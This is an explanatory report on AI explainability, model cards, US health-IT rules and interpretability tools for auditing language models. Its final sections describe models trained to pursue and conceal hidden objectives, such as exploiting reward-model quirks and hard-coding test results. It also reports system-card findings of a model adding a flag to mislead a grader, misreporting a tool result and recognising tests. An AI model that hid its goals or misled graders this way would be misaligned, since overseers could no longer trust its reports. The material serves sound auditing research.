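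Another design asks clinicians for their own assessment and compares it with the model's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 clinicians to work with conventional resources or with a language model that described where its assessment agreed and disagreed with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% on average when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, against 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, though this was not significantly better than the clinicians who worked with it. If that result held on real patients, it would be hard to argue that clinicians improve accuracy by reviewing the model's reasons, and the case for keeping them in charge would rest more on responsibility and on catching rare failures.

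All of these experiments used prepared cases and measured the accuracy of answers, not what happened to patients. The researchers also chose the share of wrong advice. A hospital can't infer from the results how often its own staff would be misled.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) anticipated much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, arguing that current methods cannot reassure a clinician or patient about an individual decision. A heat map can show that part of a lung mattered, but not whether the network responded to fluid, the outline of the heart or some feature of the film. The clinician has to fill that gap herself, and people tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. A map that highlights a sensible place will therefore increase her trust in the model, whether or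 not that trust is justified.

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, as a more direct way than explanations to establish that a model works. Medicine already accepts some drugs on this basis. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because evidence showed it was effective. Ghassemi and colleagues still see a role for explanation methods when developers troubleshoot or audit a model.

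The Epic sepsis model supports their argument, because researchers exposed its weakness by testing only its accuracy. Regulators are also exploring more demanding validation. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing to assess medical devices that use generative AI somewhat as medical schools assess physicians. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then confirm its performance under clinical conditions, using evidence ranging from old patient records to a prospective study. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and sets no current expectations.

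The main objection is that validation can miss faults that an explanation would reveal. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee argue that testing on outside data is not enough because the same shortcut may exist at other hospitals. If those hospitals also mark the films of their sickest patients differently, a network that relies on the markers will pass there too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should be required to use explanation methods before any clinical deployment.

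*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a readable model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its plots showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma aggressively and more of them survived. If hospitals had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent these patients away without the care that had helped them survive. Validation on past outcomes would have scored the model higher for this mistake at any hospital with the same practice. A trial in which the model guided care might have revealed the mistake, but only by putting patients at risk.

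Rudin's preference for readable models fits this case, since developers can see an effect like the one for asthma and remove it before deployment. This approach works much better for tables of clinical measurements than for scans.

Both sides accept explanations as a tool for people who develop or audit a model. They disagree about whether that use should be compulsory and what clinicians should see. The trial results support Ghassemi and colleagues on heat maps but don't settle whether clinicians should see written reasons. A hospital with a limited budget would do better to validate a model on its own patients and have specialists audit it for shortcuts than to add heat maps to every scan.

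### Accounting for a past decision

These trials tested whether an explanation improved the clinician's next decision. None measured whether the explanation was true. An investigator asking why a patient received the wrong treatment needs a true explanation, even one that would not have helped the clinician at the time. Beebe had no use for a full list of the sepsis model's inputs in the middle of a shift, but a reviewer could use one to confirm that the model did not account for leukaemia.

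The clinician's decision and the model's output also need separate explanations. A physician may have followed the software, ignored it or reached the same conclusion independently, and a heat map explains only the software's output. Because the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' study changed participants' conclusions, a reviewer would want to know what the screen showed and whether the physician had recorded an opinion before seeing it. In one workflow in Everett and colleagues' study, clinicians gave their assessment before the model did, which would leave such a record.

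If the software used a language model, the model's written reasons are part of the record because they may have influenced the physician, but they are not evidence of how the model reached its output. A heat map is easier to recompute than these reasons if the hospital or the software's maker still has the scan, the network's weights, and the layer and disease score used to calculate the map.

Patients have weaker rights to an explanation than borrowers do. US law requires lenders to tell refused borrowers the principal reasons, but there is no similar general requirement for diagnoses influenced by software. In the EU, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, such as software that reads scans. A patient harmed by a misread scan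 would more likely depend on her medical records and on a court or regulator willing to obtain the manufacturer's files.

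## Model cards and system cards as evidence

A reviewer investigating why a hospital's software misjudged a patient will often start with the documents that came with it. These may include a model card, a structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The developer writes the card, and buyers can rarely see the model itself, so they have to separate the claims they can check from those they must take on trust.

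### One card, field by field

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) because developers were releasing trained models with little information about where the models worked. Above all, they asked developers to report performance separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. An average can hide poor performance in one group. For example, a model that is right for 93% of 900 patients and 63% of another 100 is right for 90% overall.

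Their paper includes a card for a network that detects smiles in photographs. It has nine sections.

| Section | Content of the smile detector's card | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developers, date, version, type of network | Compare the version with the one in use; take the training method on trust |
| Intended use | Finding smiling photos or describing pictures to blind people, not judging emotions | Compare with how the buyer uses the model |
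| Factors | Tests by age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting also likely to matter | Look for relevant groups that the developers left out |
| Metrics | Four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5 | Compare the threshold with the one in use |
| Evaluation data | Held-out part of a public set of celebrity photos | Obtain the same photos |
| Training data | Another part of the same set | Take on trust, unless the developers open their records |
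| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group, with margins of error | Recompute, if she can run the model |
| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures | Judge whether the list is reasonable |
| Caveats | No labels for skin type; only two gender categories | Test for limits that the list omits |

The quantitative section is the most useful because an auditor could check whether its results are correct. It shows, for example, that many of the older men the network labelled as smiling were not smiling. Anyone with the model and the public photos can repeat that calculation.

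A hospital that buys a commercial sepsis model can seldom rerun the developer's test, because the test data are another hospital's patient records. Suppose the model card reports an AUC of 0.80, but the model reaches only 0.70 on the buyer's own patients. The buyer then knows it should not rely on the model, but not that the developer misreported anything, because its patients may differ from those in the test.

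None of a model card's nine sections is for explanations. A developer could report a global explanation, such as the ten inputs with the largest average SHAP shares, under quantitative analyses, along with the reference and settings that produced it. A shortcut found in an audit would belong under caveats. A list of top inputs could have helped with the earlier Epic sepsis model. If doctors' own orders had ranked high, a hospital committee could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or repeating what the doctors already thought. A buyer can check part of the list without seeing the code by changing an input and rescoring the patient.

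### HTI-1 and its 31 source attributes

Model cards began as voluntary documents. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes an example card that makers may follow, and the EU AI Act requires similar content in technical documentation. The US health department went further for software inside hospital record systems.

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health IT. Participation is voluntary, but few developers opt out. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that doctors and hospitals need certified software to join a Medicare programme that affects their payments. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified products supported more than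 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians when ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule.

HTI-1 introduced duties for predictive tools from 1 January 2025 (ONC, 2023). Predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores, rely on relationships learned from data. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) contrasts them with rule-based tools, such as a prompt to book a follow-up within the 12 weeks a guideline recommends.

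For each predictive tool that a developer supplied with its certified software, users had to be able to see 31 facts, which ONC calls source attributes. The regulation arranges them in nine groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, source of funding, what the output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users; whether the tool informs or replaces a decision |
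| Uses to avoid | 2 | Known risks, unsuitable settings |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data and how well they represent the intended patients |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place and who ran it |
| Performance | 5 | Results on the developer's own data and on outside data |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks performance; results on local data |
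| Updates | 2 | Schedule for updating and correcting the tool |

*ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from the health records association AHIMA, explains that the attributes were meant to help an organisation judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish information on how they did so. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, adds that selected users had to be able to write or revise the attributes, so a hospital could document a model from elsewhere.

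HTI-1 made developers disclose more than most buyers could have negotiated, but left gaps that matter to an auditor. No attribute explained an individual prediction. Developers only had to identify sensitive inputs, such as race, sex, date of birth and social circumstances, so a developer could comply without mentioning that its sepsis model depended on doctors' orders. A developer with no external validation could mark that information as unavailable. This was still very useful to a committee, because a vendor that had never tested its model at another hospital had to admit it in a standard place.

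### HTI-5 removes the attributes

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes in a rule known as HTI-5. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later, and the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review, it removes the attributes from the decision-support criterion, along with users' ability to view and edit them. It also removes the duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep the attributes and risk practices up to date.

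ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed 14, keeping the privacy and security criteria after objections. It still removed the model card requirements. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it also removed the attributes for rule-based tools.

The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, summarises the four reasons in the proposal:

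- Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes, and ONC knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened or edited one.
- The benefits that the agency had predicted for transparent AI had not appeared.
- Other technology companies in healthcare had no such duty, which made oversight inconsistent.
- Removing the duty would encourage innovation by reducing developers' costs.

ONC also argued in the final rule that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic (2026) reports savings of $108.1 million a year, which ONC values at $1.55 billion in total, in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. That figure covers the whole rule, so it overstates what the model cards cost. ONC also assumes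 that developers will invest their savings rather than lower their prices, so hospitals should not expect lower prices to offset the cost of doing their own checks.

California's letter draws on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that the state began in August 2022. Many hospitals said they had little insight into how a tool worked and relied on the vendor's own assessment that it was unbiased. Some had removed race from the data without reporting any check on whether this reduced bias. The state argued that if clinicians find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association also asked the agency to keep the criterion, and that the proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments.

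The strongest objection to ONC's first reason came from commenters who said that the attributes' main readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. A purchasing committee reads a card once, before it signs, so the card can serve its purpose even if bedside staff ignore it for years. National Law Review notes that ONC relied on reports of low clinician engagement from developers, who pay for the cards.

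The evidence for keeping the cards is also thin. California cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. People who join such a group probably care about transparency already, and they may rate it as important without reading the cards. A count of how often a card had changed a purchase would be better evidence for either side.

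The discrimination rule that ONC relies on requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals still have this duty, but they must now ask each vendor for information that the source attributes gave them for many tools. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6. It is unclear whether that rule would include new transparency duties.

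### What the public can learn about a cleared device

FDA review is not a full substitute for model cards and system cards, because the agency doesn't review many decision-support tools. When it reviews a device, it usually publishes a summary, and researchers have scored the contents of these summaries.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) covers 1,012 devices up to December 2024 and checks each device's summary for 17 kinds of information about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Summaries published after the FDA's 2021 principles on good machine-learning practice scored only 0.88 points higher. Nearly half the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported measure of performance.

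Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The summaries omitted the study design for 46.7% of the devices, the training sample size for 53.3% and demographic information for 95.5%. A hospital whose patients are older or poorer than average therefore usually can't tell from the summary whether anyone tested the device on similar patients.

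*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products certified for the EU market. The documentation contained between 6.4% and 60.9% of the information sought, with a median of 29.1%.

These scores measure disclosure, not safety. The FDA sees a maker's full submission, so a test missing from the summary may still have taken place. But a buyer can't easily tell an untested device from one whose tests are confidential. A maker also gets credit for reporting a number whether or not it is right.

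### The Coalition for Health AI's card

The coalition publishes its own template, called an applied model card. It has entries for the developer, the intended use and workflow, the target patients, and the settings in which users should avoid the tool. It also covers known risks and biases, any general-purpose model inside the product, and the source of funding.

The coalition asks for more detail on results than the 2019 format does. Developers report on three areas: usefulness and efficacy, fairness, and safety and reliability. For each, they state the goal of the measure, the result and how to interpret it, the type of test, the data, and why they consider the method valid. A vendor that claims "94% accuracy" would have to state what it counted as correct, which patients the data came from, and why that measure suits the intended use. An auditor could then at least attempt a similar test.

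According to the California Department of Justice, the coalition introduced the card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. The card remains voluntary and the developer fills it in, so a hospital has no remedy for a false entry unless the card is part of its contract. The department cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products.

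### Answering for a model that someone else built

Banks have the same problem on a larger scale. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while about half said they partly understood it. Third parties supplied about a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named, so a fault in one supplier's model could affect many banks that hold the same incomplete documents.

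The buyer of a model is still responsible for it. A US lender, for example, must give accurate reasons for refusing credit even if a vendor's model made the decision. Vendors often have good reasons to withhold a model's weights, training data and code. The training data may contain other customers' records, and a competitor could copy the model from its weights.

Without any of these, a buyer can still rescore past cases and score altered versions of them, as a validator would, and can track what happens after people review the output.

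Records from Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which vendors use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance, show how much this last check can reveal. Nonalgorithmic reports, from documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests and that 84% were approved after clinician review. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Some of these requests may have needed more documents rather than a better model, but a reversal rate that high justifies asking the vendor for an explanation. The vendors earn part of their fee from savings on denials, the kind of interest that HTI-1's funding attribute could bring to a buyer's attention.

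Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. For an auditable explanation, the contract would also need to cover some things that HTI-1 left out:

- the method, reference and settings behind any explanation the product displays;
- access to a fixed version of the model for test cases;
- notice before the vendor changes the model, with time to repeat those tests;
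- a way for an independent examiner to see confidential material when a decision is in dispute.

A national hospital chain could probably get most of this. A rural hospital with one possible supplier might get none of it, which is the best argument for setting a minimum by regulation. Legal 500 also reports that commenters on HTI-5 warned that vendors could bring back functions they no longer have to supply and charge extra for them.

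### What the EU requires from makers of general-purpose models

A vendor, like its customer, may rely on a model it did not build, such as a language model from a large laboratory. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply and includes a standard documentation form.

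The Act gives authorities access to more information about a model than it gives companies that build products on it. Providers must tell those companies the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters and accepted formats, as well as the type and origin of the training data and how they curated it. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can also request the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the computing power and energy used. Providers that sign the code's transparency chapter commit to keeping the documentation for ten years after a model's release and normally answering product makers' requests within 14 days. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties.

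This documentation gives a product maker better information about the model's origin than a typical HTI-1 buyer had. It does little for a bank that buys the finished product, because if a vendor builds an income-checking tool on a laboratory's model, the vendor receives the documentation and the bank depends on what the vendor passes on. From December 2027, the vendor will have to supply instructions for use if the tool has a high-risk use such as credit scoring. Outside the high-risk categories, the bank has to obtain anything more than the vendor provides by contract.

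The documentation also doesn't report how well the model performs the bank's own task. A validator can learn from it that the model has 70 billion parameters and was trained partly on data from public websites, but not how often the model misreads payslips.

### A system card and a validator's file

The system card is the most detailed public document for the best-known language models. In it, a laboratory describes a released model's capabilities and safety tests. It covers far more than a model card, including dangerous uses, false statements, bias and attempts to get around the model's restrictions. Banks and hospitals often keep system cards in their files, although laboratories write them for other readers.

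A system card may report tests of a model that customers cannot buy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes both an early version of the model and the version the company launched, and it often illustrates risks with the early one because that version had few safeguards. These examples help show the public what the safeguards achieve, but a bank could not rely on them as evidence about its own system.

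For a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and fills in their monthly income, a validator needs different evidence from what a system card provides:

| Question | What a system card offers | What the validator needs |
|---|---|---|
| What was tested? | A general model, sometimes in several versions | The exact version, with the bank's prompt, settings and software |
| How well does it work? | Benchmarks and safety tests | The error rate on the bank's own statements |
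| What could go wrong? | Misuse, dangerous capabilities, harmful text | Wrong incomes, more often for some groups than others |
| Who ran the tests? | The laboratory and outside testers it chose | People independent of the bank's project team |
| What happens after an update? | Perhaps a new card or an addendum | The same tests on the new version |

A hospital committee's list would be much the same, with its own patients' records in place of the bank statements and missed diagnoses in place of the wrong incomes.

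The bank's configuration can matter as much as the model. If the prompt doesn't specify whether a transfer from the applicant's own savings account counts as income, the model may include it on some statements and leave it out on others. Laboratories can't test for this because they don't know the bank's prompt. The system card is still worth keeping in the file, mainly because it helps the validator decide what to test. For example, if it reports that the model invents figures when a page is hard to read, the validator should include blurred scans in her sample.

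System cards also age quickly, because providers change the models behind a product name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the later version added formatting marks around its code. A person would hardly notice those marks, but a bank's software might fail to read the answer. These models are long out of date, and many providers now offer dated versions that stay fixed for a time. Providers still retire old versions, though, so a bank can only postpone a change.

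A validator can prepare for model updates by keeping a fixed set of test cases. Suppose the model misreads 15 of 500 statements, an error rate of 3%. After an update, it misreads 14 statements that it previously read correctly and correctly reads 4 that it previously misread, which brings the total to 25 errors, or 5%. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time, so she has good reason to delay the update. Delaying would still be the right decision for the bank even if the laboratory's new system card showed improvement on every benchmark.

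Some laboratories now include interpretability experiments in their system cards, with results about the model's internals that a customer could not obtain by prompting it. A validator without access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, has to take these results on trust, as with the training-data section of a model card.

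## Red-teaming language models with interpretability tools

Red-teaming means looking for harmful or hidden behaviour in a model before others find it. People who red-team a language model usually write difficult prompts and read the answers. Anyone who has the model's weights can also examine its activations while it produces those answers, and some laboratories now do this before releasing a model. This work is relevant to banks and hospitals because the explanation methods that suit credit scores work badly on text.

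### Why input attribution serves language models poorly

Suppose a bank gives a language model 3,000 tokens of an applicant's statements, and the model writes a 200-token credit memo. The model picks each token of the memo separately, so a method like SHAP would have to attribute each of the 200 outputs to at least 3,000 inputs, producing at least 600,000 attribution scores. The analyst could instead explain a single output, such as the word "refuse" in the last line. But by then the model's input includes the memo so far, so much of the attribution may go to its own earlier phrase "income appears irregular", and the bank would still have to explain where that phrase came from.

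Like a heat map on a scan, an attribution shows which inputs mattered but not how the model interpreted them. If the line "transfer, €500" gets a large share of the attribution, a validator can't tell whether the model treated the money as salary, savings or a sign of financial trouble, each of which would be a different reason for a refusal. To tell them apart, researchers look at the activations between input and output.

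### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has just one meaning. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper on language models in finance, attributes this to compression, since a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, shallow network that rewrites the list as a few active features from a much larger dictionary.

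If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder first computes the features f and then uses them to rebuild an approximation x̂:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets most features stay off. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

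The first term measures how much information the reconstruction loses. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and whose weight λ the developer sets.

A toy case shows how the penalty works. Suppose the activation is two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features. "Salary" adds in the direction (1, 0), "transfer" in the direction (0, 1) and "regular monthly payment" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Salary at 3 and transfer at 4 together rebuild the activation perfectly, and so does regular monthly payment at 5 alone. The total activity is 7 with the first solution and 5 with the second, so training favours the single feature.

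The penalty distorts the result slightly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the feature is 4.95, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two common alternatives. One keeps only the K largest features for each token, and the other switches off any feature below a learned threshold.

*PSF-Med* (2026) applies an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text. About 77 features are active on a typical token, and the reconstruction leaves 0.54% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Even a small loss can matter if it affects something the model needs, so researchers also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions suffer. The autoencoder's set of features may also be incomplete, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out. If an auditor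 finds no feature for ethnicity, the model may still represent ethnicity in a way the autoencoder missed.

### Labelling a feature and testing the label

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name one, an analyst, or more often another language model, reads the passages that activate the feature most and writes a short label. The analyst can then test the label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Suppose the analyst uses the label "bankruptcy" to predict activity on 50 passages, and the feature is active on 40 passages, 36 of which were predicted. Then 72% of the predictions are correct, and they catch 90% of the active passages. The F1 score, which averages these two rates but gives more weight to the lower one, is 0.80.

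*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of domain-specific autoencoders, reports F1 scores of 1.00 for a feature labelled "infectious mononucleosis" and 0.94 for one labelled "taste sensations". The paper presents these as examples of clinically relevant features, so typical labels may score lower.

Even a label with a perfect score describes only when a feature is active. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output. A feature of the first kind can have an accurate label but no influence on the answer.

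Researchers test whether a feature influences a model's output by steering. They add or subtract a multiple of the feature's direction in the activation and see how the output changes. A validator who suspects that a model counted a €500 transfer from the applicant's own savings as pay could switch off the "salary" feature on the line for that transfer. If the stated monthly income drops from €3,000 to €2,500, the result supports the label. She should also disturb a few unrelated features by the same amount, because any large enough disturbance can change a figure.

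### A blind audit for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and challenged teams who did not know the objective to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and a chat model can learn to exploit the scorer's quirks. The researchers first trained the Haiku variant on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper that listed 52 quirks supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these quirks and to conceal that it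 was doing so. The auditors had to identify what all the odd behaviors had in common, so finding one of them was not enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the model's objective. Some teams could examine the model's internals, and the auditors used sparse autoencoders alongside other techniques. Access to the training data was crucial to success. Four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

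Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent working alone solved the same audit in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the agents on the same test, which may have inflated these figures.

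The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained on data that left those documents out. An autoencoder may therefore work partly as an indirect way of searching the training data. A bank auditing a vendor's model rarely has that data, so it would be in the same position as the agents that failed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the audit with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses sentences instead of a dictionary of features. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. The two are trained to make the reconstructed activation close to the original. Agents with this tool found the root cause without any access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder trained on generic text did not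 reliably help. When the natural language autoencoder was trained on a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned individual quirks but never the idea of a reward model that linked them.

### Benchmarks of auditing tools in 2026

Tests that use a single planted objective are narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each time made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses matched, which is a generous rule.

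| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that makes the model continue many fragments of raw text | 58.0% |
| A tool that makes the model write the user's next message, many times over | 53.2% |
| A tool that supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read activations. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that used the model's internals helped to find it. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. An insurer could try the same method on a claims assistant that it suspects of treating some customers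 differently.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Agents uncovered its behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an autoencoder, and 15 with either of two text-only tools. On another model, which faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found relevant features, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

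All of these behaviours were planted, and the way they were planted may make them unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that each quirk was about equally strong whatever the method. Four tools for reading or steering activations still varied widely in success depending on the method, the quirk and the underlying model. The tools often did worse when the researchers had blended the quirk into the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. They did far worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. An auditor therefore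 can't assume that a tool with a good record on planted flaws would catch a natural one.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, went on to test natural behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, samples a model's answers to real users' prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30. The names had caused most of the errors, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment.

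The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the result of such an edit. A strong language model read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for both models under study and for predictors from three different developers. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. In an analysis of the natural language autoencoder, its descriptions linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

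This is strong evidence against treating a feature label as a reason, and it comes from researchers with little incentive to discredit the tools. Karvonen was the lead author of the work on activation oracles, and three of the team co-wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders. The test has two limits. The team barred steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment, so the result doesn't count against labels that have passed a steering test. All the behaviours could also be traced to something in the prompt, whereas laboratories mostly use these tools where no prompt edit would reveal the cause.

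### Interpretability findings in system cards

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and on Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several findings:

| Behaviour | What the activations suggested | What the finding changed |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages | The model represented the user as a native speaker of the other language long before it switched | The team found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
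| Opus 4.6 reported 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492, without mentioning the conflict | The model had worked out 491 while reading the question | The team saw a clash between two answers, not a plan to deceive |
| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and added a flag claiming it had not | The model represented the flag as a way to mislead a grader | The team had evidence of reasoning about grading that the written output lacked |
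| Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer in a safety test | The model represented the scenario as a constructed test | The team plans to check for such awareness in future audits before release |

These findings helped Anthropic better diagnose its models. The account does not link any of them to a decision to delay or restrict a release, so it is unclear how much they affected release decisions.

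In the calculator case, the model's answer did not come from the calculator it had called. If this happened at a bank, the log would be complete and traceable, but an auditor would see a calculator call followed by an answer and naturally, but wrongly, assume that the answer came from the calculator. The bank can catch such cases with a simple program that compares every reported figure with the tool's output.

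The fourth finding affects how a validator should read the test results in a system card. The team checked 50 points in each of a set of transcripts from 16 evaluations and marked a transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. It marked more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test in writing. If a model behaves differently when its activations represent a test, its scores may not carry over to a bank's customers. The percentages are useful only for comparing conditions, because nobody can observe the true rate.

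Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, for example by naming a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur over several tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that the interpretability examples in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 are mostly hedged. They also gave a language model plain accounts of four behaviours from the natural language autoencoder paper, and concluded that it could have guessed each cause without the autoencoder.

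These findings remain company claims. The three benchmarks described earlier use models that anyone can download, and their researchers have released code and data, so a validator can cite the benchmarks as published measurements.

### A model's stated reasoning as an explanation

A much easier option for deployers without access to a model's weights is to read the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this text as a true explanation only if the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the written steps. If the model can also go straight from prompt to answer, the steps may look sensible and even agree with the answer without having produced it.

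Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and comparing the answers with and without it. If the answer changes, the hint had an effect, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

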